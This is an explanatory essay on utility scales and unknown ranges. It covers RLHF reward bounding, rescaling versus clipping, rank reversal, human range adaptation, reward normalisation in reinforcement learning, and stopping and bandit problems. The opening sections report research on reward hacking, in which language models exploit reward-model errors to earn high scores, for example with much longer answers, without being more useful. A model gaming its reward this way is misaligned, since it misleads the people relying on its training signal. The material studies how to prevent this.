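If the error had an exponential tail with a mean of 1, a one-in-a-billion answer would have an error of only about 21, and the same trick would raise the average score by about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error has a light tail, weakening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility. When it has a heavy tail, some policies get arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the original model. They also searched for extreme scores from existing reward models and found them consistent with a light tail, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ, since heavy tails are common in the real world.

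In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers much more. In the Pareto example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 6.9, more than 500 times the KL divergence. In their experiments with heavy-tailed scores, higher-order Rényi penalties limited the growth of extreme scores better than a KL penalty did, and kept the proxy and gold rewards in closer agreement. Their guarantees cover errors whose chance of exceeding t falls like e^(−t^θ) for some positive θ. When θ is below 1, the tail is heavier than an exponential one but still lighter than any Pareto tail. To choose a suitable penalty, developers therefore need to know something about errors larger than any they have seen.

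### Bounded rewards in training

Developers can also limit the reward itself. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract the score of a reference answer, r₀, from the score of the new answer, r, and train on

1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r₀))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again. It gives the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. The curve is steepest when the two answers score equally, and it flattens as the new answer's score rises above the reference's. Raising the score from 5 to 10 above the reference adds only 0.007 to the reward, so the language model gains little from raising it further.

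Fu and colleagues trained a model with two billion parameters on about 33,000 examples, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward model agreed with about 70% of the comparisons in a test set. After the model had trained on the data once, another language model compared its answers with those from before reinforcement learning, adjusting for length. An unchanged model would win 50% of these contests.

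| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score divided by its running standard deviation, after subtracting the running mean | 0.03% |
| Score clipped at one standard deviation from the mean | 0% |
| Score rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67% |
| Bradley–Terry probability against reference answers | 71% |

With the raw score, the model's answers more than doubled in length and lost almost every comparison, even as the reward model scored them higher and higher. Clipping failed just as badly, although it limits the reward, possibly because the mean and standard deviation came from scores seen during training, so the limits could rise with the scores. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues put fixed ceilings on the score, and lower ceilings gave better win rates. Multiplying the KL penalty by ten also helped.

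They repeated the comparison between the raw score and the Bradley–Terry probability on four models with a second dataset. Training on the raw score eventually made three of the models worse, and two of these collapsed. The fourth improved steadily with either reward. Most of the judging was automatic, but two of the researchers also rated 200 pairs of answers from one bounded run. One preferred the trained model 70% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

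The bounded reward improved the final model far more than it improved the best model reached during training. Fu and colleagues say that it has a limited effect on peak performance and that its main advantage is making it less critical when developers stop training. It also helped less with an algorithm that doesn't train a separate network to predict rewards, which supports their view that very large rewards do much of their damage by destabilising that network. These results are good evidence for bounding rewards in this kind of training, but they aren't evidence that the value of answers is bounded.

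A bound doesn't correct the reward model's errors either. If the model overrates a bad answer by 10 points, the answer still gets a reward close to 1. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which studies selection among answers with rewards capped at 1, notes that a heavy tail then means that many answers score just below the cap. The scores of the good and the overrated answers among them may be too close to tell the two apart reliably.

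The lower limit on the reward can also lead training to favour a model that occasionally gives catastrophic answers. An answer as good as the reference gets a reward of 0.5, and one that scores 0.1 higher gets 0.525. Suppose a model gives the slightly better answer 99% of the time and a catastrophic one the other 1%. Its average reward is about 0.52 even if the catastrophe gets 0, so training favours it over a model that always matches the reference, however low the catastrophe's raw score. Training on the raw score would favour the safer model if the catastrophe scored more than about 10 points below the reference.

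## Revising the scale when an outcome falls outside it

Suppose the traveller wins the raffle, and the polar voyage turns out far better than she had imagined. A questioner offers her a choice between the mountains for certain and a lottery between another such voyage and the hotel, and she is indifferent when the chance of the voyage is 25%. If the voyage's utility is v, then 0.25 × v = 1, so v is 4, although she had meant her scale to stop at 1.

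### Moving the ends

She could leave the voyage at 4. If she wants the scale to end at 1 again, she can divide every utility by 4, which puts the voyage at 1, the mountains at 0.25 and the coast at 0.15, and leaves the hotel at 0.

This is a rescaling, so all her earlier choices stand. She still prefers the coast, whose utility falls from 0.6 to 0.15, to a 50–50 gamble between the hotel and the mountains, whose expected utility falls from 0.5 to 0.125. She is still indifferent between the coast and a 60% chance of the mountains, because 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. She needs only one new gamble to place the voyage on the scale, and can then divide her old utilities by four without repeating any of the old gambles.

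A new worst outcome moves the zero as well. Suppose she survives a shipwreck, and afterwards finds the hotel exactly as good as a coin toss between the mountains and another wreck. The wreck is then at −1 on her original scale. If the lowest utility is L and the highest is H, each utility u becomes

(u − L)/(H − L).

With L at −1 and H at 4, the wreck is at 0, the hotel at 0.2, the coast at 0.32, the mountains at 0.4 and the voyage at 1. She likes the hotel no better than before, although its number has gone up.

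Rounding the converted values can erase the difference between outcomes. If the new best outcome were 1,000 times as far above the hotel as the mountains are, the coast and the mountains would both round to 0.00.

### What clipping loses

Clipping keeps the old numbers and records the voyage as 1, the same as the mountains. Suppose the traveller can have either the coast for certain or a 20% chance of the voyage, with the hotel otherwise. On the original scale the lottery is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and the coast 0.6, so she should choose the lottery. If she clips the voyage at 1, the lottery is worth only 0.2 and she chooses the coast. She should take the lottery whenever the chance of the voyage is above 15%, but on the clipped scale she would take it only above 60%.

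Clipping at the lower end makes her take too much risk. If she records a shipwreck as 0, the score of a ferry to the mountains equals its chance of arriving, so she will choose it over the coast unless its chance of sinking is above 40%. With the wreck at −1, she should refuse any ferry with more than a 20% chance of sinking.

She can put off rescaling for as long as she likes, but she can't undo clipping, because once she has recorded both a 4 and a 400 as 1, the difference between them is lost. Clipping does offer some protection against a number that is badly wrong, as health economists found with their −39s. For a single new outcome, it is better for the questioner to ask her whether she is indifferent between the coast and a 15% chance of the voyage, as she should be if 4 is right.

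### Numbers that need converting too

She may have written down other numbers that depend on the old unit. Suppose she has a rule to book any holiday above 0.5 without looking further. After dividing her utilities by 4, she would turn down both the coast and the mountains unless she also lowered the threshold to 0.125. Similarly, if she forgot to convert last year's rating of 0.5 for a city break, the city break would rank above the mountains, now at 0.25.

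How she should convert a number depends on what it measures:

| Stored number | Original scale | After a new best at 4 | After a new best at 4 and a new worst at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for booking | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.3 |
| Loss from cancelling a trip | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| β, her reliability per unit of utility | 4.6 | 18.4 | 23 |

A threshold is a level of utility, so it changes exactly as the utilities do. The loss from cancelling is a difference between two levels, so she rescales it but ignores the shift in the zero. The β of the Bradley–Terry model must grow as the utilities shrink. With β at 4.6, the model predicts that she picks the mountains over the coast 86% of the time. If a researcher rescaled her utilities after the voyage but left β alone, the prediction would fall to 61%, although her behaviour had not changed.

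Totals over several people need the same care, as do weights on criteria.

### Rank reversal

Suppose a guest scores three guesthouses for view and for food, sets the worst on each criterion to 0 and the best to 1, and gives the two criteria equal weight. She then hears of a fourth guesthouse, D, with no view and astonishing food:

| Guesthouse | View | Food | Total before D | Total after D | After D, with food's weight multiplied by 4 |
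|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 1.6 | 0.85 | 1.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 40 | – | 1 | 4 |

B leads before D appears. D widens the range for food from 10 points to 40, so A's 4 points now score 0.1 instead of 0.4, and B's 10 points score 0.25 instead of 1. A moves into first place, even though A and B haven't changed and D doesn't win.

The guest kept her weights equal, but each point for food now counts a quarter as much as it did. Multiplying food's weight by 4 restores the original trade-off and puts B back ahead of A. It also corrects D's rank by putting it first. The guest had been valuing a point for food the same as a point for the view, and on that basis D has 40 points in total and B has 16.

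Even an option that is no better than any of the others on either criterion can do this. For example, if the new option scored 0 for view and −30 for food, A would total 1.85 and B 1.6.

*PEJWAK* (2026), which proposes a new method for scoring options, reports a test of this kind with five criteria. The added option was worse than every original one on all five, yet adding it reversed the order of three pairs. Every removal of options moved an end of at least one scale, but five removals reversed no pairs. The paper also proves that an option's score cannot depend on the other options if the analyst fixes the weights and the ends of each scale in advance. An option beyond the fixed ends then needs a score below 0 or above 1, and clipping that score would bring back the errors described above.

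*On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces the systematic study of rank reversals to Belton and Gear. They examined the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which builds scores from pairwise comparisons, and found that adding a dominated or nearly identical option could reorder the rest. Saaty and Vargas replied that a reversal isn't necessarily a fault, because a new option may legitimately change the context of the decision. According to *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (2025), Wang and Triantaphyllou took the opposite view in 2008, treating reversals as irregularities and proposing tests for them. One test replaces a losing option with a worse one and checks whether the winner stays the same.

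Saaty and Vargas have a point if the new option teaches the guest something. Once she knows that food can score 40, she may care less about the difference between 4 and 10. But she should then lower the weight deliberately, by as much as her opinion has changed. Under range normalisation, the difference shrinks by three-quarters even if she hasn't changed her mind.

### Range adaptation in experiments

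People may rescale outcomes without intending to. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, had 60 people learn by trial and error which symbol in each pair was better. In one pair, each symbol paid either €1 or nothing, with a 75% chance of €1 for one symbol and 25% for the other. Another pair had the same chances but a prize of 10 cents. Two further pairs involved losses. People then chose between symbols from different pairs, without seeing the results.

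The worse €1 symbol was worth 25 cents per pick on average, and the better 10-cent symbol only 7.5 cents. But people picked the 10-cent symbol in 71% of the choices that included it, and the €1 symbol in only 41%. They also picked a symbol that lost 10 cents a quarter of the time more often than one that won 10 cents a quarter of the time.

The model that best fitted these choices values a prize partly by its amount in euros and partly by its standing within the pair, where a prize of either size counts as 1. If standing has a weight of ω, the better 10-cent symbol is worth 0.75 × [ω + 0.1 × (1 − ω)] and the worse €1 symbol is worth 0.25. The 10-cent symbol is worth more when ω exceeds 0.26, so even people who give most weight to the amount can mistakenly choose it.

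A 2021 experiment repeated the test with 800 people and prizes of 10 points or 1 point. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, report that people learned the 10-point and 1-point pairs of symbols about equally well, choosing the better symbol 71% and 67% of the time, respectively. People later chose between a symbol that paid 10 points a quarter of the time and one that paid 1 point three-quarters of the time. The first was worth more than three times as much on average, but people chose it only 42% of the time.

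A cautious person might reasonably prefer a good chance of one point to a small chance of ten. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023) tested that explanation in *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, with 561 people in 11 countries. After learning from experience, people picked the more valuable symbol only 33% of the time, and they did worse than chance in every country. When the same people read the chances and prizes for both gambles, they picked the more valuable one about 60% of the time, so caution can't account for the error.

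These people seem to have made the same mistake as the traveller with her unconverted city break. They learned each symbol's value on the scale of its own pair, then compared those values directly when symbols from different pairs appeared together. In *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, Bavard and Palminteri (2023) ran eight experiments with a total of 500 people to investigate which scale people use. Range normalisation gives a 50-point option a value of 1 if people learned it as the best in a set running from 14 to 50, but only 0.5 if they learned it as the middle option in a set running from 14 to 86. As predicted, people chose it less often in the second case. Adding a third option to a set didn't make the best one less popular, which counts against a rival theory that people divide each value by the sum of all the values in the set.

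The range formula still did not fully match people's choices. People chose the middle options almost as rarely as the worst ones, rather than at a rate halfway between those for the worst and the best. Among options that had been the best in their sets, they also chose those worth 86 points more often than those worth 50, although the formula gives both a value of 1.

#### Goals and habits

Molinaro and Collins propose instead that people get an extra reward for achieving their goal of picking the best option available. A middle option earns no extra reward, which would explain why people treat it so much like the worst. This model best described about 34% of the 800 people, and range adaptation best described about 19%. People gave the extra reward more weight when they had seen the results of both symbols or had practised one pair at a time. Conditions that help people learn which option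 is best may therefore make them worse at comparing it with options from elsewhere.

Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, dispute both accounts and argue that people come to prefer whatever they have often chosen. In one group of their tasks, two pairs had equally good best symbols, but the alternative was much worse in one pair than in the other. When people had to choose between the two best symbols, 73% picked the one from the pair with the larger gap, which they had also chosen more often while learning. In another task, people practised the pair with the smaller gap 50 times and the other pair 30 times. Only 29% then picked the best symbol from the pair with the larger gap.

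A theory based on range alone can't easily explain that reversal, because extra practice doesn't alter the range. In a further task, the best options in a narrow and a wide set both averaged 70 points, so range normalisation predicts indifference between them, but 74% preferred the one from the wide set. Wagner and colleagues also reanalysed earlier experiments, including those with the €1 and 10-cent symbols, and found that their model fitted better than the alternatives they tried. Repetition is hard to separate from value, though, since people repeat choices they think are good.

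Other details remain open. *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* assumes that people combine two ranges, one for the whole task and one for the current choice. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), which looks for the same bias in language models, notes that the bias in people varies with the order of the trials and with their expectations. On any of these accounts, someone who has learned to value the best option in a poor set highly may choose it over a better option from a rich set.

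### Whether a seven stays a seven

Suppose a patient rates her back pain 6 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain she can imagine. She then has a kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same back pain 4. A doctor comparing the two numbers would think her back had improved. To check, he could ask her to rate the earlier pain again on her present scale.

Surveys of life satisfaction may have this problem across whole countries. At any one time, richer people tend to report more satisfaction than poorer people, but average satisfaction may hardly rise as a country grows richer over the decades. This is called the Easterlin paradox, after the economist Richard Easterlin. One explanation is that lives have improved but people now have a higher standard for a 10.

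*Scaling the Easterlin paradox* tests whether people have stretched the scale on which they rate their happiness, using about 650,000 answers from a German survey between 1991 and 2022. If people stretch the scale, an event that makes the same difference to their happiness will change their rating by less. The average measured effect of five major life events fell by about 35%. If the events matter as much as they used to, one point now covers about 1.54 times as much happiness (1/0.65). The paper concludes that people may be underreporting their happiness by up to 50%.

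Whether people have become happier depends on which end of the scale moved. Suppose the scale used to run from 0 to 10 in some fixed unit of happiness and now covers 15.4 units. If all the extra length is at the top, someone who still answers 7 has risen from 7 units to 10.8. If it is all at the bottom, the scale runs from −5.4 to 10, and the same person has fallen to 5.4 units. In both cases, the effect of life events on reported happiness falls by 35%. That effect would also fall if the events had come to matter less, for example because losing a job no longer costs a family as much.

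People's memories can help us find out which end of their scale moved. In *Is it possible to raise national happiness?*, Prati and Senik combine people's ratings of their present lives with their ratings of the past. Suppose a woman once rated her life 8, and now gives that same year a 6. We need a second year to tell which end moved. If she also lowers another year from 4 to 3, her new ratings are three-quarters of the old ones, so her zero hasn't moved and only the top has risen. If she lowers it from 4 to 2 instead, she has moved both ends up by two points without stretching the scale.

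Using their correction, Prati and Senik find that Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, in line with income, health and education. The correction relies on memory, however, and someone who likes to think her life has improved may rate her past too low. Her scale would then appear to have changed when it hadn't. The German study has a different weakness, so the agreement between the two makes their findings somewhat more credible, but neither method observes the change of scale directly.

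A simple conversion may not exist. Multiplying old ratings by one number and adding another works only if each point on the scale covers the same amount of satisfaction. *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) draws on long interviews about how people answer to challenge the standard assumptions about these ratings, including that one. People also disagree about whether anything needs correcting. A commenter on the online post *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* doubts that the paradox is real, citing a review in which reported happiness had risen in most countries.

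### Growing rewards in learning systems

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and learns to predict the return, which is the total of future rewards, usually with less weight on later ones. As the program improves, it may receive rewards far larger than any it received early on. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which strategy is best, but it can ruin learning, because larger errors cause larger adjustments to the program's neural network.

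*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tests a standard algorithm, A2C, on a simple game called Catch, with and without an addition called Pop-Art, and averages 12 runs of each version. A score near 0 is no better than random play.

| Rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Programmers can limit large rewards by clipping them to a range such as −1 to 1, but two rewards of 1 will then count for more than a single reward of 100.

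#### Rescaling without forgetting

A common alternative is to subtract a running average μ from each return and divide by a running standard deviation σ. *K-Score* (2026) calls this simple and effective but warns that it causes problems when the reward distribution changes during learning, as it often does when the program's behaviour changes. Suppose the average return rises from 5 to 10 while the standard deviation stays at 5. A return of 10 now scores 0 instead of 1, so any predictions the program stored on the old scale are wrong. *K-Score* instead treats each return as a noisy reading of an underlying signal and keeps updating its estimate of that signal.

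Pop-Art, from *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), converts the stored predictions whenever the scale changes. The network produces a normalised number g, and the program's actual prediction is μ + σ·g. When the averages change to μ′ and σ′, the program adjusts the last layer of the network so that g becomes

(μ + σ·g − μ′)/σ′.

The actual prediction then stays exactly the same. If μ stays at 0 and σ rises from 1 to 4, a normalised value of 0.6 becomes 0.15, as the coast's utility did. One adjustment to the last layer converts the normalised predictions for every situation.

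Pop-Art can still be slow to adjust to a change. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), each update moves the averages 0.03% of the way towards the latest returns, so they would take about 2,300 updates to cover half the distance after a sudden jump. That version also keeps σ between 0.0001 and a million, which limits how far the scale can adapt. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) found that Pop-Art did much worse than its own method on Atari games. It suggests that the delay may be the cause, since its training data included highly rewarding situations from the start, and the network could change drastically before the averages caught up.

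*Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests that Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a network, already cancels many differences in scale. When the researchers replaced Adam with a simpler method that doesn't rescale, their program played little better than at random.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that normalising the returns from each round of training makes a standard class of algorithms unaffected by rescaled rewards. Multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to each, leaves the normalised returns unchanged. The proof assumes that every attempt lasts the same number of steps. If attempts varied in length, adding a positive constant to each reward would favour longer ones. Health economists cannot move the zero on their scale for the same reason. The result also does not cover agents that give each other incentives. An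 incentive of fixed size would matter less if every other reward quadrupled, so it would need to be rescaled too.

#### Ignoring the extremes

Range normalisation is fragile because a single extreme reward sets the scale for all the others. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) instead divides rewards by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, an idea taken from DreamerV3, a 2023 learning program. Suppose 99 rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the hundredth is 1,000. Range normalisation would squeeze the 99 into the bottom thousandth of the scale, and dividing by the standard deviation would spread them over only about 0.01 units. Dividing by the percentile gap would spread them over about 1.1 units, so the program could distinguish them again. But the scale would have no upper limit, and the large reward would score about 1,100.

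When programmers know the largest possible reward, they can set a limit in advance. *Transformer-Empowered Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Sequence-Aware Service Function Chain Partitioning* (2025) uses rewards between 0 and 1. If each step counts 99% as much as the one before, the return cannot exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100. Multiplying every reward by 0.01 therefore keeps every return between 0 and 1 without clipping. The traveller can't use this method because it requires a known maximum.

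Limits on returns can matter a good deal. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a program that scales rewards and keeps returns within bounds. When researchers removed the bounds, the program's average score for balancing a pole fell from 999 to 694, but its score for catching a ball in a cup hardly changed. Removing the reward scaling instead made no difference to either task, though it hurt performance on some others.

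Logarithmic compression, which DreamerV3 also uses, replaces a positive amount x with ln(1 + x) and treats negative amounts symmetrically. A thousand becomes 6.9 and a million becomes 13.8, so a huge new reward no longer causes a huge error. The logarithm has no ceiling, unlike the bounded curves, and the program can recover the original amount exactly.

A program that records rewards on a logarithmic scale must convert them back to their original sizes before it averages over chances. Suppose it can choose between a sure reward of 30 and a coin toss between 0 and 100. The coin toss is worth 50 on average. But the logarithms of one plus each reward average 2.31, which converts back to only about 9, so a program that averaged the logarithms would take the 30. It can avoid this mistake by estimating the probability of each of many reward sizes, spaced evenly on the logarithmic scale, and using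 those probabilities to average the sizes themselves. Forty steps of 0.5 from zero reach about 485 million. A larger reward would still need clipping or a longer scale.

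## Choosing while the range of outcomes is unknown

Rescaling corrects a scale after an outcome has fallen outside it, but people often have to choose before that happens. The traveller may have to accept or refuse each holiday before she sees the next, or she may choose among the same few options many times and learn only about the ones she picks. Mathematicians have worked out how much she loses in both cases by not knowing the range of possible outcomes.

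### Stopping by rank

Suppose an agent offers the traveller n holidays, one at a time and in random order. She can compare each holiday with the earlier ones, but she can't go back to one she has refused, and she must take the last if she refuses all the others. She wants the best of the n and counts anything else as a failure. Mathematicians call this the secretary problem, after a version about hiring. *Secretary Problems as a Source of Benchmark Bounds* (Samuels, 1993) quotes a version that Martin Gardner published in 1960, in which someone writes positive numbers on slips of paper and a player turns them over one by one. The numbers can be small fractions or larger than a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros), so the player knows nothing about the scale.

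A holiday can be the best of all only if it beats every earlier one. The traveller therefore refuses the first r holidays to set a standard, then takes the first that beats them all. She succeeds with holiday number i if it is the best of the n, which has probability 1/n, and if she hasn't stopped before reaching it. She won't have stopped if the best of the i − 1 earlier holidays was among the r she refused automatically, which has probability r/(i − 1). Multiplying these and adding up over every i after r gives

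(r/n) × [1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)].

With ten holidays and r = 3, the chance of success is 39.9%. As n grows, the chance approaches x·ln(1/x), where x is the share of holidays she refuses automatically. This limit is highest when x is 1/e, where it also equals 1/e, or about 37%. No rule based only on ranks can achieve a higher limit.

The rule works on any scale, but its aim is odd. If the best holiday is among the first 37%, the traveller ends up with the last one on the list, whatever it is. With 100 holidays, this alone makes the average rank of her choice worse than 19th. If she aims for a good average rank instead, she can keep it below 3.87 however many holidays there are. Samuels credits this result to Chow and colleagues in 1964. She refuses about the first 26%, then accepts any holiday that is the best so far, and later also the second best so far, the third best and so on.

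### What magnitudes add

She may also be able to use the holidays' utilities. Suppose these are independent draws from one distribution. If she knows the distribution, she doesn't need to refuse any holidays just to set a standard. With 50 still to come, she should take a new best if it is above roughly the 98.4th percentile. How much her chance of getting the best improves depends on what she knows:

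| What she knows about the utilities | Chance of getting the best, for large n |
|---|---|
| The exact distribution | 58.0% |
| Normal, with unknown mean and standard deviation | 58.0% |
| Uniform, with known width but unknown position | 43.5% |
| Uniform, with both ends unknown | 36.8% |
| Only the ranks | 36.8% |

Except in the first and last rows, these are the best chances she can guarantee whatever the unknown values are. Samuels (1979), in *Minimax Stopping Rules When the Underlying Distribution Is Uniform*, proved that when the ends of the range are unknown, someone who knows that the utilities are uniform and can measure each one exactly can guarantee no better chance than someone who only ranks them.

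A change of scale helps to explain why. At any point, the traveller can relabel the lowest utility so far as 0 and the highest as 1. She learns nothing about the true ends of the range from where the other utilities fall between these two, because a uniform distribution spreads them evenly whatever the ends are. On this scale, every record of the same length gives her the same information about what is still to come. When a new best arrives, she therefore needs to know only how many holidays she has seen and how many remain.

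If the traveller knows the width of the range but not its position, she can compare that width with the span of the outcomes so far. Petruccelli (1980), in *On a Best Choice Problem with Partial Information*, analysed this case for utilities spread over an interval of length 1. If the outcomes so far span nearly the whole interval, the best of them must be close to the top. With 50 holidays left, she should accept a new best if the span is at least about 0.96, and otherwise continue.

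The normal case is more surprising because she knows neither the centre nor the spread, yet in the long run she does as well as if she knew both. She can estimate the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution from ordinary holidays, and these two numbers determine how likely every extreme is. With a uniform distribution, only the best and worst holidays so far give any information about the endpoints. The advantage in the normal case comes entirely from assuming that the distribution keeps its shape beyond the holidays seen so far, so it is only as reliable as that assumption.

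Knowing the offers' utilities, and not just their ranks, can help a little even when the shape of the distribution is unknown. Samuels gives an argument for two offers, where ranks alone give a 50% chance of picking the better one. Suppose the traveller picks a number in advance and takes the first offer only if its utility is above that number. If the number falls between the two utilities, she is certain to pick the better offer. Otherwise she has a 50% chance. If the number falls between them with probability c, her chance of success is (1 + c)/2, which is more than 50% whenever c is above zero. But if she has no idea of the scale, she can't tell whether c is 20% or one in a billion.

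### Paying a low price

Most people would happily accept the second-best offer if it were nearly as good as the best. In his 1979 report, Samuels considers a buyer who hears n prices in turn and wants to pay one that is, on average, as low as possible within the range. He measures this by the price's quantile, which for a uniform distribution is how far up the range it lies. (The quantile rule for choosing between lotteries uses the same word for a point in each lottery's own distribution.)

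The lowest of n prices is on average about 1/n of the way up the range. When n is large, a buyer who knows both ends of the range can expect to pay a price about 2/n of the way up. A buyer who doesn't know the ends can guarantee an average of 3.48/n, and one who uses only ranks gets 3.87/n. Magnitudes help because ranks can't show when the second-lowest price is almost the same as the lowest. A buyer who doesn't know the ends should let about 29% of the prices go by, then accept any price close enough to the bottom of the range seen so far. Halfway through 100 prices, that means a price within about the lowest 2% of that range.

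Measuring prices instead of ranking them helps the buyer fairly little. It can recover only about 21% of the gap between 2 and 3.87, because the rest comes from not knowing the ends of the range.

### Maximising expected value

A person who maximises expected utility cares about the average value of what she gets. *Prophet Inequalities for Independent Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution* (Correa, Dütting and colleagues, 2018) compares her average with that of a prophet, who knows every offer in advance and always takes the best. It assumes that no offer has a negative value. She can always get at least 74.5% of the prophet's average if she knows the distribution. Without knowing it, she can still get at least 36.8% by using the 1/e rule, because the rule catches the best offer with that probability.

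Correa and colleagues prove that for large n she can't guarantee more than that, even though she now gets credit for a good offer that isn't the best. Their argument is easiest to follow with two offers whose values are whole numbers. A rule is then an infinite list of the probabilities of accepting a first offer worth 1, 2, 3 and so on. Any infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains an infinite sublist whose members are almost equal. If the offers take only the values matching that sublist, the rule accepts the first offer with almost the same probability whatever it is worth. Ramsey's theorem extends this to any number of offers. For every rule, there is an infinite set of values within which the size of a new best offer has almost no effect on the chance of accepting it.

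They then build a distribution from those values. With 100 offers, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth at least a million times as much as any ordinary offer. Such an offer has about a 1% chance of appearing, but it accounts for nearly all of the prophet's average. The traveller's average therefore depends almost entirely on accepting that one offer, which is the secretary problem again. A suitable choice of values makes the advantage from picking a number in advance negligible, though not zero.

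The traveller can do much better if she has seen other draws from the same distribution, such as last year's offers:

| Offers seen beforehand | Share of the prophet's average she can guarantee |
|---|---|
| None, or a vanishing fraction of n | 36.8% |
| n − 1 | At least 63.2% |
| n | At least 63.2%, and at most 69.3% |
| A large enough multiple of n² | As close to 74.5% as she likes |

With n − 1 samples, the traveller accepts the first offer if it beats them all. Otherwise, she adds it to the samples, removes one at random, and compares the next offer with the new set. Each time, the offer and the n − 1 samples behave like n fresh draws, so she accepts with probability 1/n. An accepted offer is the best of n draws, so its average value equals the prophet's. Her share of the prophet's average is therefore the chance that she accepts any offer at all, 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 65.1% for ten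 offers and never falls below 63.2%.

These are strong reasons to keep a record, as long as the source of the offers hasn't changed. If this year's agent has better contacts than last year's, the old offers set too low a standard.

### Repeated choice and regret

A person who makes the same choice many times can learn from earlier results. Suppose the owner of a booking website sends each customer to one of two agencies and earns a commission that varies from sale to sale. She sees only the commission from the agency she chose. Researchers call such choices bandit problems, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

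The measure of success is regret, the payoff lost on average by not taking the best option throughout. If a site can use either of two agencies and one pays Δ less on average than the other, using the worse one N times adds ΔN to the regret. The site has to try both agencies to find out which is better, so it can't avoid regret altogether.

A common solution is to be optimistic about whatever one hasn't tried much. An upper confidence bound (UCB) strategy scores each option by its average so far plus a bonus, such as

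range × √(2·ln T / N),

where T is the total number of choices and N is how often the site has tried that option. It then takes the option with the higher score. An agency that did badly in its first few sales keeps a large bonus and gets another chance. As N grows, the bonus shrinks, and the site stops using the worse agency once its bonus is about equal to Δ. Suppose commissions run from £0 to £10 and the agencies' averages differ by £1. With 100,000 customers, the site then tries the worse agency about 2,300 times and loses about £2,300. Ten times as many customers would raise the loss by only about £460, because it grows with ln T.

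The growth rate changes if the agencies can be as hard to tell apart as possible. If their averages differ by about range/√T, the site may not know which is better even after T sales, and using the worse one throughout loses about range × √T. The best rate that can be guaranteed is therefore ln T for a fixed problem as T grows, but √T for the worst problem at each T. A site that knows the range can have both guarantees at once.

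### The cost of an unknown range

Hadiji and Stoltz (2020) show in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* that a site that doesn't know the range has to give up one of these guarantees. Suppose its strategy keeps regret below range × Φ(T) in every problem, whatever the range is, where Φ(T) grows more slowly than T. Then on each fixed problem that includes a worse option, its regret must eventually grow at least as fast as T/Φ(T). The best worst-case guarantee has Φ(T) of order √T, which makes T/Φ(T) of order √T too. A strategy with that guarantee must therefore have regret of order √T even on easy problems, where a site that knew the range could keep regret to order ln T.

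The proof starts with a fixed problem in which one agency's average payment is Δ below the other's. It then changes the worse agency to pay 2Δ/ε more than its old average with a small probability ε, and otherwise to pay as before. This raises its average by 2Δ, making it the better agency by Δ. The site can't distinguish the two problems until it receives the large payment, and the chance that N tries all miss that payment is (1 − ε)ᴺ. If the site tries this agency far fewer than 1/ε times, it will probably keep neglecting it in the changed problem and lose about ΔT.

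The worst-case guarantee rules out such a loss. The range in the changed problem is about 2Δ/ε, so regret there can't exceed (2Δ/ε) × Φ(T). If ε is 8Φ(T)/T, this limit is ΔT/4. The site must therefore try the agency often enough to find the large payment, which takes on the order of 1/ε, or T/(8Φ(T)), tries. Until it finds that payment, it can't tell the two problems apart, so it has to make those tries in the original problem too, where each one costs Δ.

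Hadiji and Stoltz also give a strategy, AHB, that achieves the trade-off. The user picks α, with 1/2 ≤ α < 1. Regret grows as T^α in the worst case and as T^(1−α) on a fixed problem. With α = 0.9, for example, the fixed-problem rate is only T^0.1, but the worst-case rate is T^0.9.

Only the upper end of the range causes the difficulty. If the site knows the highest possible payoff, it can get a ln T rate on fixed problems without knowing the lowest, but knowing the lowest doesn't help if the highest is unknown. This is because the site keeps using an agency it overrates and eventually sees the bad results, but it stops using one it underrates and may never see the good ones. Learning this way is more acceptable for commissions than for shipwrecks, because the site discovers a hidden loss by suffering it. The worst-case bound also grows in proportion to the range, so it means little when one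 outcome could be catastrophic.

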